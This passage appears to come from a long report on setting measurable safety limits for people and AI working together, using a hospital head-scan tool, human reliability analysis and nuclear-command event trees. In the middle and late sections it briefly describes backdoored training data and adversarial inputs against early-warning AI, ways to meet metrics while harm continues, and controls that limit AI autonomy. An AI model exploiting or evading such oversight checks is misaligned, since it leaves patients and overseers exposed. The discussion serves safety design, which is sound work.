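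The update shows how the margin works. It raises the tool's misses from 50 to 80 per 1,000 bleeds. An afternoon clinician who still catches four in five leaves 16, and wrongly dismisses 10 correct flags, for a total of 26, or 2.6%. The overall rate becomes

0.6 × 2.6% + 0.4 × 7.4% ≈ 4.5%,

which breaks the limit and triggers an investigation before the hospital reaches 6%.

### Confidence, subgroups and the worst cases

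A measured rate of 3.2% may be partly due to chance, so the requirement must specify how confident an assessor has to be that the true rate is within the limit, and who has the burden of proof. Suppose a trial includes 100 bleeds and the hospital misses four. That is too little evidence to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above or below the 4% limit. The hospital therefore fails if it must prove that it meets the limit. If the regulator must prove a breach instead, the tool stays in use and patients bear the risk that the true rate is too high. The hospital should have to prove that it meets the limit before it relies on a new tool, even though the number of cases it needs rises steeply as the true rate approaches the limit.

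The 3.2% average also hides the results for busy nights, and it may hide differences between groups of patients. The National Commission treats health equity as a critical part of safety and performance, according to HTN. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a government press release, reports that researchers held workshops with 78 members of the public to inform the Commission's work. One of the five principles from those workshops was that AI should not result in worse care for any group.

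That principle is different from an equal limit for everyone. Suppose scans of patients over 80 are harder to read, and the hospital's miss rate for them falls from 12% to 8% when the tool arrives. The hospital would fail an equal ceiling of 6% and might withdraw a tool that helps these patients. It would pass a rule that no group may do worse than before, but older patients would still face twice the risk that the hospital accepts elsewhere. It seems most sensible to make the no-worse rule a condition of use and the equal ceiling a target with a deadline. Both are hard to check for small groups, because in a group with 25 bleeds a year, one miss adds 4 percentage points to the miss rate.

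A 4% limit also treats a large bleed that could kill within hours the same as a trace of blood that a later scan would probably catch. The hospital could set a much lower limit for large bleeds. If it misses too few of these to estimate a rate, it can investigate every miss.

The finished requirement might read:

> The clinicians and the current version of the tool shall together miss at most 4% of bleeds, with 95% confidence, on adult head scans taken by day and night on the hospital's two scanners. A report that takes longer than an hour counts as a miss. They shall report bleeds on at most 5% of clear scans. The miss rate on any type of shift shall not exceed 6%, and no patient group shall do worse than before the tool was introduced. The hospital shall investigate every missed large bleed.

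Most people in the hospital will remember this as "at most 4% of bleeds missed".

### Giving human involvement its own criteria

The ordinary busy night meets this requirement, with a miss rate of 5% against a limit of 6% for any type of shift. But the clinician adds nothing on that shift, since the tool alone would also miss 5%. A requirement based only on performance does not count this as a failure. The hospital may still care, because a clinician who has stopped looking closely will be little help when the tool fails in a new way.

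One answer is to set measurable criteria for human involvement too. Boardman and McNeish describe example system requirements drafted by a NATO research group, HFM-330, for the six dimensions of human control. The drafts leave the quantities in square brackets for each project to fill in after its own analysis. Each project also chooses an acceptance test, which will often involve watching users work with the system in a live or simulated setting. The table pairs the drafts with values that the head-scan hospital might choose.

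| Dimension | What the system must provide, in the HFM-330 draft | Invented value for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | "[sufficient freedom of choice]" to affect its behaviour | The clinician can report a bleed, report none or refer any scan to a colleague |
| Ability to affect the system | "[sufficient functionality]" to change its behaviour, and a way to limit its effects, such as by time, place or type of action | The clinician can overrule any flag, and the shift leader can switch the tool off within a minute |
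| Time | "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and the system, predict what it will do, decide and act | At least 90 seconds per unflagged scan at the busiest hour |
| Understanding of the situation | Information for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of the present, and of any later period when the system will act unsupervised | In simulations, clinicians correctly state the patient's main symptoms in 95% of cases |
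| Understanding of the system | Information for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of its state | In simulations, clinicians notice within five minutes that the tool has stopped working |
| Ability to predict | Information to predict its behaviour with "[sufficient accuracy]" | Clinicians correctly predict whether the tool will flag a scan in 80% of test cases |

The drafts also call for training environments in which staff can learn the system's limitations under realistic conditions.

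The hospital should base the 90-second figure on evidence about outcomes. It could simulate night shifts with 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds per scan, and choose the shortest time at which the joint system stays within its limit. If a manager picks 90 seconds only because it seems careful, the rule is still prescriptive, even though it is numerical.

These drafts have two weaknesses. First, as Boardman and McNeish acknowledge, they describe a system technically capable of supporting human control, so a clinician who has 90 seconds may still use only 10. Second, they leave each project to decide what is "sufficient". That suits a field as varied as defence, but two projects could choose very different values and both claim to comply, so somebody independent would have to approve the values. Many of the lines also assume an "appropriately trained" person, which would need defining too.

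### What regulators have written for four sectors

The three nuclear regulators say their 2024 paper sets out principles and is neither a requirement nor guidance. They classify uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how autonomous the AI is. When a failure would be serious, the classification depends mainly on whether a person can verify the output before anyone acts on it. Engineers have time to check the output of an AI that helps them design a safety system, but there may be no time to check one that optimises a control system. By this test, the head-scan hospital's use of AI moves from the first category towards the second every busy night, although its equipment and written procedure stay the same.

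The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also wrote that no method existed for quantifying the probability that an AI component within a system will fail, and that testing alone could not provide significant assurance of most AI systems' safety. This is a problem for any numerical requirement, though less so in a hospital that sees 1,000 bleeds a year and can count the ones it misses. Serious reactor accidents are far too rare to count, so the regulators look for assurance in the design of the wider system, such as conventional controls that keep the AI's outputs within a safe range.

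The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes three levels of AI. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 works with a person as a team, and level 3 is advanced automation that acts much more independently. EASA's first rule proposal on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025 as NPA 2025-07, covers the first two levels. Under the proposal, companies would mainly have to provide evidence about how they developed the system and how people will work with it. Aviation also has a numerical standard for equipment, under which failures that would cause a catastrophe should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Separate rules on cockpit design deal with crew error, so the numerical standard does not limit the errors a pilot and an AI make together.

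The International Maritime Organization's (IMO) code for autonomous ships is goal-based. For each area, such as navigation, it states a goal, the functions needed to achieve it and the performance expected. The code also keeps a fixed human role, requiring every autonomous ship to have a human master who is responsible for it. The master may be ashore but must have the means to intervene when necessary. The first version of the code is voluntary, and the IMO plans a mandatory one for 2032.

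On 6 October 2026, the UK government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations on AI in healthcare, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). This does not yet change the law. Most of the main recommendations concern processes: staged authorisation of new models, monitoring in use, regular performance reports and a toolkit with which hospitals can assess their own readiness. One is for the MHRA to consider regulating software by its function, which would make it easier to set a performance standard for each use. Another is for the MHRA to give manufacturers guidance on human factors (how people actually work with equipment) when developing, designing and testing devices. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, particularly welcomes that guidance in *Our response to the National Commission's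 recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

| Sector | Outcomes | Steps, processes and capabilities | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Safety as the overall aim, with no failure rate for AI | Independent layers of protection, monitoring, training, planned handover between AI and people | None |
| Aviation | Failure rates for equipment, by severity | Evidence about development and human factors, by level of AI | Proposal |
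| Shipping | Goals and expected performance for each function | A responsible human master who can intervene | Voluntary at first |
| UK healthcare | Safety, performance and equity, without a common error rate | Staged authorisation, monitoring, version records, human-factors guidance | Accepted recommendations |

The outcomes these texts set are mostly for equipment or for the whole ship or service. They specify roles, training and the ability to intervene for the people who work with the AI. A limit like the hospital's on joint failure by people and AI would be new in each sector.

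Public opinion may favour keeping both kinds of rule in healthcare. Participants in the workshops for the National Commission gave accuracy top priority, but they also considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI. A hospital that met its 4% limit with no clinician involved would satisfy only their wish for accuracy.

### The objection that AI is too varied

Coglianese and Crum would object to making a fixed limit the main form of regulation. They argue that AI products differ too much and change too fast, and that regulators usually know less about a system than its developers do. Harmful outputs may also be too numerous or too hard to define, or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor.

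They would instead require each firm to document what its system is for, identify how it could fail, and follow a continuing cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. A regulator could also require outside audits and specific practices such as red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plans might have called for more night-time testing before the fatal self-driving crash in Arizona.

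Some evidence for this approach comes from other fields where products vary widely. Research found less toxic air pollution in American states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after regulators required food producers to plan for safety hazards. Neither result is about AI, where harms can be harder to trace than polluted air or contaminated food.

The head-scan hospital shows why the objection is serious. A head scan can also show a tumour or a fractured skull. If a tool that draws attention to bleeding causes clinicians to overlook more tumours, measuring missed bleeds won't detect the problem, but a duty to search for unexpected harms might. A fixed limit also gives a hospital with a miss rate of 3.9% little reason to improve, even if a better tool could reduce that rate to 1%.

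But much of the objection concerns rules for AI in general. The hospital's requirement covers one finding, on one type of scan, with one tool, and leaves the tool's design open. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for narrow uses, and also allow targeted fixed rules alongside a management system. For example, a regulator could require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks for instructions on self-harm.

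The disagreement is therefore about general-purpose systems, such as a chatbot that clinicians can ask about anything. A hospital could set limits for a few approved uses, such as checking drug doses, and use a managed process to find problems with the rest. The less common uses would then have weaker protection, and a hospital that cannot accept this should restrict them.

Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms under management-based rules may produce the required plans and analyses purely for show, and they conclude that some kind of audit is necessary. Knowing the hospital's miss rate lets an auditor judge whether its safety programme works, rather than mainly confirm from the paperwork that it exists. The HFM-330 drafts suggest a way to combine the approaches. The regulator writes the requirement with the quantities left blank, the hospital proposes and justifies values, and the regulator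 approves or rejects them.

### Meeting the limit while harm continues

Any count of missed bleeds is only a proxy for harm, and a hospital can meet a limit on it without protecting patients, most simply by leaving misses undiscovered. Suppose the hospital finds 940 of 1,000 bleeds and misses 60. It later learns of 35 misses because those patients return, but the other 25 patients go elsewhere or die without a post-mortem. Its recorded miss rate is then 35 of 975 known bleeds, or 3.6%, which is within the limit. The true rate is 6%, the point at which it should suspend the tool. This can happen without anyone cheating, and a hospital that follows its patients less carefully will record an even lower rate.

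Staff can also change how they report. If clinicians write "small bleed cannot be excluded" on every doubtful scan, the hospital will record fewer misses, but the doctors who receive those reports will learn less from them. The limit on false alarms catches this only if that wording counts as reporting a bleed.

A tool can also score well for the wrong reason. Coglianese and Crum describe how a model for chest X-rays might classify images by the timestamp in the corner rather than the patient's chest. If the sickest patients in the test data arrived at night, the timestamp would predict disease well. The tool could pass its test and then fail at a hospital with a different pattern of admissions.

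Criteria for human involvement are probably even easier to meet without serving their purpose. If a rule requires 90 seconds per scan, a software supplier can disable the approve button for 90 seconds, and the clinician can answer email in the meantime. The hospital would then meet the time criterion without the clinician giving the scan any more attention.

The best way to find undiscovered misses is to have independent experts reread a random sample of the scans that the hospital reported as clear. This takes time, and the experts will miss some bleeds too, but it does not depend on patients coming back. The hospital should also use the time per scan to help explain its miss rate, but never in place of it.

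### Safeguards that stay mandatory

Even an accurate miss rate applies only to the conditions in which the hospital measured it. If an update at two in the morning disabled half the tool's detections, it would harm patients that night, but an annual average might not show the change for weeks. Some safeguards should therefore remain compulsory however good the measured rate is.

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect defence in depth, the nuclear industry's practice of layering safeguards, to remain applicable to AI. They also recommend pairing AI with the simplest technology that can prevent its unknown failures from causing harm. In the head-scan hospital, the mandatory layers might be:

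- Clinicians can overrule the tool, and the shift leader can switch it off.
- Staff regularly practise reading scans without it, so that they can cope when it fails.
- A clinician fully reads the scan of any unconscious patient, whatever the tool reports.
- The hospital can return to the previous version of the software after a bad update.

The rule about unconscious patients is deliberately prescriptive. It works without AI, a new member of staff can learn it in a minute, and it protects patients who cannot report that they are getting worse. If 50 hospitals use the same AI tool, the rule also gives them some protection against a fault in the tool that affects all of them at once. The nuclear regulators warn of such common-cause failures where several reactors use the same AI.

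Each extra layer takes time clinicians could spend on doubtful scans, so a regulator should keep the list short and drop any layer that turns out to prevent nothing. Having layers also does not justify using AI everywhere. The nuclear regulators note that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so severe that using AI at all would be very hard to justify. In others, the benefit clearly outweighs the risk. For example, an AI-controlled machine could take over hazardous work inside a glove box, a sealed container for radioactive material, and the reduction in workers' radiation dose might far outweigh a negligible risk that the machine damages the container.

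Of the safeguards, hospitals are most likely to overrate the clinician. The nuclear regulators warn that people may stop monitoring a system that usually works well, and so stop being an effective backup. A clinician who only glances at unflagged scans will tend to miss the same faint bleeds that the tool misses, and two safeguards that fail on the same scans protect patients little better than one.

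## Estimating how often the person and the AI fail together

If a clinician and a tool tend to miss the same bleeds, an estimate of how many the hospital will miss based on their separate error rates will be too low. The hospital needs to know how often the clinician corrects the tool when it is wrong and how often they overrule it when it is right.

### The joint-failure formula

The hospital can miss a bleed in two ways. Either the tool misses it and the clinician doesn't notice, or the tool flags it and the clinician wrongly dismisses the flag. Any one bleed can go wrong in only one of these ways, so the hospital can add the probabilities:

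P(joint failure) = P(AI wrong) × P(person fails to correct it) + P(AI right) × P(person wrongly overrides it).

Both of the person's probabilities are conditional on what the tool did. The chance of failing to correct the tool applies only to bleeds it missed, and the chance of wrongly overriding it applies only to bleeds it flagged. A hospital is more likely to know how many bleeds a clinician misses overall.

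In the running example, the tool misses 5% of bleeds and a clinician working alone misses 10%. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* gives similar rates for 197 real scans that showed bleeding. The AI missed 4.1% and routine radiology reports missed 8.1%.

The tool's 5% miss rate can be multiplied by the clinician's 10% to give a joint miss rate of 0.5% only if their errors are independent, meaning that the clinician does as well on the bleeds the tool misses as on the others. In the earlier figures for a quiet afternoon, the clinician failed to catch 20% of the tool's misses. Suppose a trial shows that a clinician who studies every scan in full still misses 40% of the bleeds that the tool misses. The uncorrected misses then come to 5% × 40% = 2% of all bleeds. If the clinician also dismisses 1% of correct flags, that adds 95% × 1% = 0.95%, for a total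 of 2.95%. When the clinician is hurried and only glances at unflagged scans, 90% of the tool's misses get through.

| Involvement mode | Tool's misses that get through | Correct flags dismissed | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 5% × 40% = 2% | 95% × 1% = 0.95% | 2.95% |
| Hurried glance | 5% × 90% = 4.5% | 95% × 1% = 0.95% | 5.45% |

The hurried clinician and the tool together miss 5.45% of bleeds, compared with 5% for the tool alone. Glancing at the unflagged scans recovers 0.5% of all bleeds, but wrongly dismissing correct flags loses 0.95%. A clinician who dismisses 1% of correct flags must catch 19% of the tool's misses to match the tool alone.

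That threshold rises as tools improve. If a new tool misses only 1% of bleeds, the same clinician has to catch 99% of its misses to break even. With a tool that accurate, wrong dismissals should worry the hospital more than careless searching.

These estimates exclude false alarms, where the clinician may help much more. The same formula works for clear scans, with a false flag counted as the AI's error.

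### Why the errors coincide

Some bleeds are hard for anyone to see. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bleeds are faint. The tool finds all 900 of the clear ones but misses half of the faint ones, which makes 50 misses. The clinician misses 40 of the faint ones and, through lapses of attention, 60 of the rest, which makes 100. The clinician never sees the tool's output, so neither can influence the other. Together they still miss

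100 × 50% × 40% = 20 bleeds,

or 2% of the total, when independence would predict 0.5%. The clinician misses 20 of the tool's 50 misses, which is where a figure like 40% can come from.

Statisticians call the extra 1.5 percentage points the covariance:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses) + covariance.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this formula, which comes from research on redundant software, to people who use computer advice. The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both the person and the tool. It can be negative if the tool is strongest where people are weakest, and such a tool could be very useful even if its average performance is mediocre.

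Two studies show positive covariance on head scans. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested one tool on scans from Geneva. The doctors in both studies, mostly trainees, read the scans without seeing the AI's output, so they could not have relied on it. The table uses the published counts for Aidoc's tool, which both studies tested.

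| | Stockholm | Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that showed a bleed | 176 | 331 |
| Missed by the AI | 17 | 53 |
| Missed by the first reader | 24 | 12 |
| Missed by both, if errors were independent | about 2 | about 2 |
| Missed by both, in fact | 7 | 6 |
| Reader's miss rate where the AI missed | 41% | 11% |
| Reader's miss rate where the AI succeeded | 11% | 2% |

In both hospitals, the number of bleeds missed by both the reader and the AI was about three times what would be expected if their misses were independent. The counts are small, so the true multiple could be quite different. It is probably higher, because neither study could count a bleed that everyone missed. The invented figure of 40% is close to Stockholm's but far from Geneva's, so a hospital should measure its own.

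A tool's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will help. One of the other tools in Stockholm found 64% of all bleeds but only 3 of the 24 that the first reader missed. Aidoc's tool found 17 of those 24.

In the Geneva study, the residents also contributed on clear scans by raising fewer false alarms than the tool. The tool wrongly flagged 5.6% of these scans, which would exceed the 5% limit on false alarms in the head-scan hospital's requirement. The residents wrongly reported a bleed on 0.4%.

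Järlevi and colleagues estimated that the first reader and Aidoc's tool together would miss 4% of bleeds. They call their model idealised because it assumes that the reader accepts every correct flag, rejects every false one and searches the rest of the scan exactly as before. In the formula, this means the reader never wrongly overrides the AI and never becomes less careful because of it.

Older research on breast screening shows how far such a model can be from practice. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) analysed a British trial of a tool that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Fifty readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the tool and once without it. They missed cancers in 24.7% of their decisions without the tool and 24.2% with it. If they had acted on every correct mark and otherwise decided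 as they did without the tool, the rate would have fallen to 14.3%.

Part of the reason was that some cancers were hard for both the readers and the tool to detect. Without the tool, readers missed 57% of the cancers it missed, compared with 14% of those it found. But when they used the tool, they also failed to act on many of its correct marks and sometimes missed cancers they had caught without it.

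Readers also relied on the tool. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of 60 cases, chosen so that the tool had missed an unusually large share of the cancers. Twenty readers saw the tool's output and 19 others did not. On cancers where the tool had placed no marks at all, 33% of decisions were correct with the tool and 54% without it. In the formula, this reliance would raise the chance that the person fails to correct the tool from 46% to 67%.

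That estimate has weaknesses. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and they had to exclude six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram. Half the cases were cancers, compared with less than 1% in real screening.

The readers' behaviour was understandable. The tool placed about two marks on an average case, most of them false, so a mammogram without marks seemed reassuring. That reassurance was usually justified, and it did harm only when the tool had missed a cancer.

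Averages can hide these effects. The original trial found that the tool made no significant difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed its data and found that the tool helped some readers and hindered others. With the tool, the 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six most discriminating readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The second group is small, and the researchers chose where to divide the readers and cases after seeing the data.

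Strigini and colleagues also used the formula to ask which improvements to a tool would help patients most. In their hypothetical example, 90% of cancers are easy, and readers with the tool miss 18.9% of all cancers.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses, when the tool is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses, when the tool is wrong | 18% | 90% |
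| Overall miss rate after a tenfold cut in the tool's misses on these cancers | 18.7% | 17.1% |

Making the tool ten times better on easy cancers barely lowers the miss rate, because readers detect those cancers nearly as well when the tool fails as when it works. The same improvement on difficult cancers helps more, although they are only a tenth of the total. Even a perfect tool would leave a miss rate of 16.6%, because readers still miss some cancers that it marks correctly.

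The mammography tool dates from the 1990s, so its error rates are little guide to those of current products. But the Swedish and Swiss results suggest that the same cases still tend to be difficult for both the person and the AI.

An AI's uncertainty can sometimes show which cases are hard. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, reports on a Dutch team that had AI handle some mammograms and sent the ones it was uncertain about to radiologists. This cut the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing how many cancers were found, but the radiologists also made more mistakes on the mammograms they were sent. Because the cases that are hard for the AI are harder for people too, a hospital that refers them to a person should allow extra time or a second reader.

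### How much involvement can vary

Once the hospital has a rate for each involvement mode, it can work out how much hurried reading it can tolerate. If clinicians fully review 70% of the scans that show a bleed and glance at the other 30%, the overall rate is

0.7 × 2.95% + 0.3 × 5.45% = 3.7%,

which is within the 4% limit. Each extra percentage point of hurried reading adds 0.025 points to the miss rate. The hospital reaches its limit when the hurried share is

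(4% − 2.95%) ÷ (5.45% − 2.95%) = 42%.

Compared with a rule that a clinician must fully review every scan, the main practical advantage of this approach is that it lets clinicians' involvement vary, provided the hospital keeps the share of hurried reviews well below 42% and can show that it does.

The bound holds only if the hospital counts hurried readings among scans that show a bleed, because the 42% refers to those scans. The rates must also come from similar patients. If busy nights bring more faint bleeds, a rate for hurried readings measured on afternoon scans will be too low. Because the rates are estimates, a sensible hospital would set its working limit lower, at perhaps 30%.

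The bound can also disappear overnight. The software update in the earlier example raised the tool's misses from 5% to 8%. With full review of every scan, the joint rate becomes

8% × 40% + 92% × 1% = 4.12%,

so the hospital breaks its limit even if nobody hurries. This calculation also assumes that clinicians work as they did before the update. Strigini and colleagues warn that a large change in a tool can change its users as well, for example by making them less attentive to a tool that seems more reliable. They still prefer modelling the person and the machine separately to relying on a trial of the pair alone. A trial might give the hospital its 3.7%, but it would not tell the hospital what to expect with a new mix of patients or a different tool.

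### Fault trees, event trees and human reliability analysis

The joint-failure formula is a small event tree. An analyst drawing an event tree starts with something that happens, such as a patient arriving with a bleed, and works forward, adding a branch wherever a safeguard might succeed or fail. With full review, 1,000 bleeds divide as follows:

- The tool misses 50. The clinician finds 30 of them and misses 20.
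- The tool flags 950. The clinician accepts about 940 and dismisses about 10.

A fault tree, like those in the Reactor Safety Study, contains the same information in reverse. For a missed bleed, the analyst would draw an "or" gate, since either route is enough to cause it. Behind that gate, each of the two routes has an "and" gate, since it needs two things to happen. Both kinds of tree are easy to draw for a hospital or a reactor, but it is hard to find the right probability for each branch, especially for branches that depend on people.

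Human reliability analysis is designed to supply those probabilities. The analyst breaks a task into steps, estimates how often people get each one wrong, and adjusts for conditions such as time pressure. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) was developed in the nuclear industry when control rooms were analogue, and its NRC handbook has a chapter on dependence between errors. Yang and Park list the five levels of dependence in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. In the standard equations, N is the chance of the second error on its own. The last column shows the result when N is 10%.

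| Dependence | Chance of a second error after a first | If N = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 14.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 22.9% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 55% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

THERP was designed for human errors, such as a supervisor failing to catch an operator's mistake. If the AI takes the operator's place, the clinician's 40% under full review falls between moderate and high dependence, and the 90% when hurried falls between high and complete. The Stockholm readers would also fall between moderate and high, and the Geneva residents between low and moderate, so assuming zero dependence would have been wrong in every case.

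The five levels rest largely on judgement, a weakness that Yang and Park try to address by updating them with experimental data. Analysts also worry that multiplying several human error rates produces implausibly small numbers, so some set a minimum for the combined figure.

Later methods pay more attention to how people think. The NRC's current method, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. The analyst considers how each could fail and which conditions make failure more likely. In the NRC's companion guidance on dependence, the analyst asks how one failure changes the circumstances of the next. This question suits AI well because when an AI fails to flag a scan it should have flagged, the scan looks safe to the clinician.

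Researchers have begun to extend these methods to AI but are still far from producing reliable numbers. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a way to find the branches. For each point at which an AI passes information to a person, the analyst asks how the output could go wrong, for instance by being inaccurate or by changing too much after a small change in the input, and then traces the effects.

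In the air-traffic example, an AI recommends an order for landing aircraft, but the controller can't understand the recommendation in time. The controller might follow it anyway, or might start ignoring the AI altogether, even when it is right. These two responses correspond to the two halves of the joint-failure formula. The method helps an analyst avoid leaving out a branch, but it gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show which branches matter.

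Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) go much further in *NuHF-Claw* and try to estimate human error while the operator is working. Their system for nuclear control rooms runs a computer model of the operator's thinking alongside a language model that estimates the chance of error from factors like those in IDHEAS. When the estimated risk passes a threshold, the system restricts what the AI may do on its own and requires human approval. They tested it on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor and report that it could predict when the interface would overload an operator.

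A live estimate could be valuable because average error rates hide the variation that matters here. But asking for approval is an odd response to a prediction that the operator is overloaded, since an overloaded operator's approval may be worth very little. The joint-failure formula must also use the chance that the operator misses an error *when the AI has made one*, which can be much higher than the operator's general error rate.

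### A ceiling on accidental nuclear launches

Saltini and Pan propose using event trees for AI in nuclear command. They want nuclear-armed states to agree that such AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then to express that goal as a number, such as a risk of accidental launch below one in 10 million per year.

They argue that promising to keep a human in the loop puts no limit on this risk, because operators may trust an AI's warning too much, or distrust it and hesitate when speed matters. They add that engineers can't trace every possible fault in an opaque system and must estimate probabilities instead. States will also use AI in different ways, and some that feel outmatched may accept more risk in exchange for speed. A common limit on the outcome could apply to all states, whatever technology they choose.

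Their event tree begins when an AI hallucinates threat data and reports an attack that is not happening. Redundant systems may correct the error automatically. If they don't, human operators may catch it by checking the original data from the early-warning system. If both safeguards fail, the false data moves up the chain of command and becomes the basis for recommending a strike. An analyst would repeat this for every event that could start such a sequence and add up the results. If the total exceeded the ceiling, the state would have to remove some uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards.

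Saltini and Pan give no probabilities for the branches. The table uses invented ones, and adds a last step for the leaders' decision.

| Step | Independent safeguards | Safeguards with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports a false attack | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| Redundant systems fail to correct it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Operators fail to catch it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
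| Leaders launch on the false report | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| **Accidental launch** | **Once in 10 million years** | **Once in 2,000 years** |

The two columns could describe the same equipment. In the right-hand column, the backup system uses the same satellite data as the AI, so it tends to repeat the error. The operators then see two systems agree and have little reason to doubt them. These common causes make the result 5,000 times worse. Independence has a much larger effect here than in the hospital because the tree multiplies more small numbers together. Even the left-hand result would use up the ceiling on one kind of false alarm.

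Realistic figures would be very hard to obtain. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines an instruction that US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, released under freedom of information law. The instruction requires the armed services to measure how reliably crews receive a valid launch order and carry it out. For one airborne link to missile sites, 99% connectivity over a year counts as satisfactory and anything below 96% as unacceptable. These figures concern failures to launch when ordered. An event tree for accidental launch needs the probability that the system produces an order it should not, which the reliability measure doesn't cover because it assumes the order is valid.

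The performance results are also secret, and Hayes finds no public method for measuring the reliability of AI in these systems. An analyst needs to know why the existing network works to draw the tree, but even commanders may not fully understand it. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had never lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months but could not really explain why the system worked so well.

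Probabilities suit random failures, but an attacker looks for conditions in which every safeguard fails at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes how attackers could hide a backdoor in an AI's training data or feed it inputs designed to distort early warning. Such attacks have no stable yearly rate, and the risk is probably highest in a crisis, when operators have the least time to check.

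The same memo recommends simulated attacks and tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. These exercises could show how often the operators and the AI would fail if a known kind of attack occurred. States could set a limit on this failure rate and keep it separate from the yearly accident rate. The failure rate would still leave out attacks that nobody has thought of.

The ceiling should also specify whether it applies to each nuclear-armed state or to all nine combined. If each state were just within it, the combined risk would be about one in 1.1 million per year. The ceiling may also conflict with the broader goal. Nobody knows today's risk of accidental launch, but if it were one in 10,000 per year, an AI that cut it to one in 100,000 would make everyone safer, even though the risk would still be 100 times the ceiling.

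Saltini and Pan accept that probabilistic methods handle human and organisational factors poorly, so they would keep defence in depth. They also acknowledge that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk unacceptable. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would reveal how inadequate a promise of human control is.

This last argument is only partly convincing. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody knows how much protection human control provides, but a state also can't show that it meets the ceiling. Saltini and Pan object that promises about human control are hard to verify, but a risk figure based on classified data would be at least as hard for a rival to check. Testing could also never directly confirm a rate as low as one in 10 million years.

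The event tree is more useful than the ceiling because a state can use it to compare designs without knowing the exact probabilities. For example, the state could ask whether operators check the raw sensor data or only the AI's summary, and whether the backup system has its own sensors. Giving the operators and the backup system separate sources of information would make a false alarm less likely to get past both, whether the true risk is one in a thousand or one in 10 million.

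## Describing and measuring trust in expected performance

Giving operators their own source of information helps only if they use it when the AI is wrong. Whether they do depends partly on how much they trust the AI. An organisation might therefore measure that trust, but a good score doesn't show that an operator is safe, because a dangerous operator can have the same score.

### Whose trust, and in what

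In the head-scan hospital, the clinician's trust is in the tool, while the assessor's confidence is in the clinician and the tool together. Patients rarely know which tool the hospital uses, so they mostly trust or distrust the hospital.

One person's trust is a poor guide to another's, and the same person's trust varies with whom or what they are trusting. In their review *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See found no reliable relationship between people's general trust and their trust in a specific person. They also note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Patients may trust a hospital for similar reasons, so their trust is little evidence of whether its clinicians trust an AI tool in the right cases.

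According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), people always trust an AI to keep a particular "contract", meaning an expectation about its behaviour, and any discussion of trust must make that contract explicit. *Trust in AI* (2022) turns this into a number: the subjective likelihood that a model will fulfil the contract, given the evidence about its behaviour. In the hospital, such a statement might read:

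> The shift leader gives a 90% probability that the current version of the tool will flag at least 93% of bleeds on adult head scans taken at night over the next month.

The two percentages are easy to confuse. The 93% is how well the tool must perform, and the 90% is how sure the shift leader is that it will. Unlike "I trust the tool", the statement gives both figures and names the task, the conditions and the period. The 90% could change if the task, conditions or period did.

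### Calibrated trust and what came after it

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces research on the subject to studies of computer-based decision aids in the 1980s, which found that users followed these aids even when the advice was clearly wrong. Lee and See describe accidents with the same cause. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators did the opposite and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call the first failure misuse and the second disuse.

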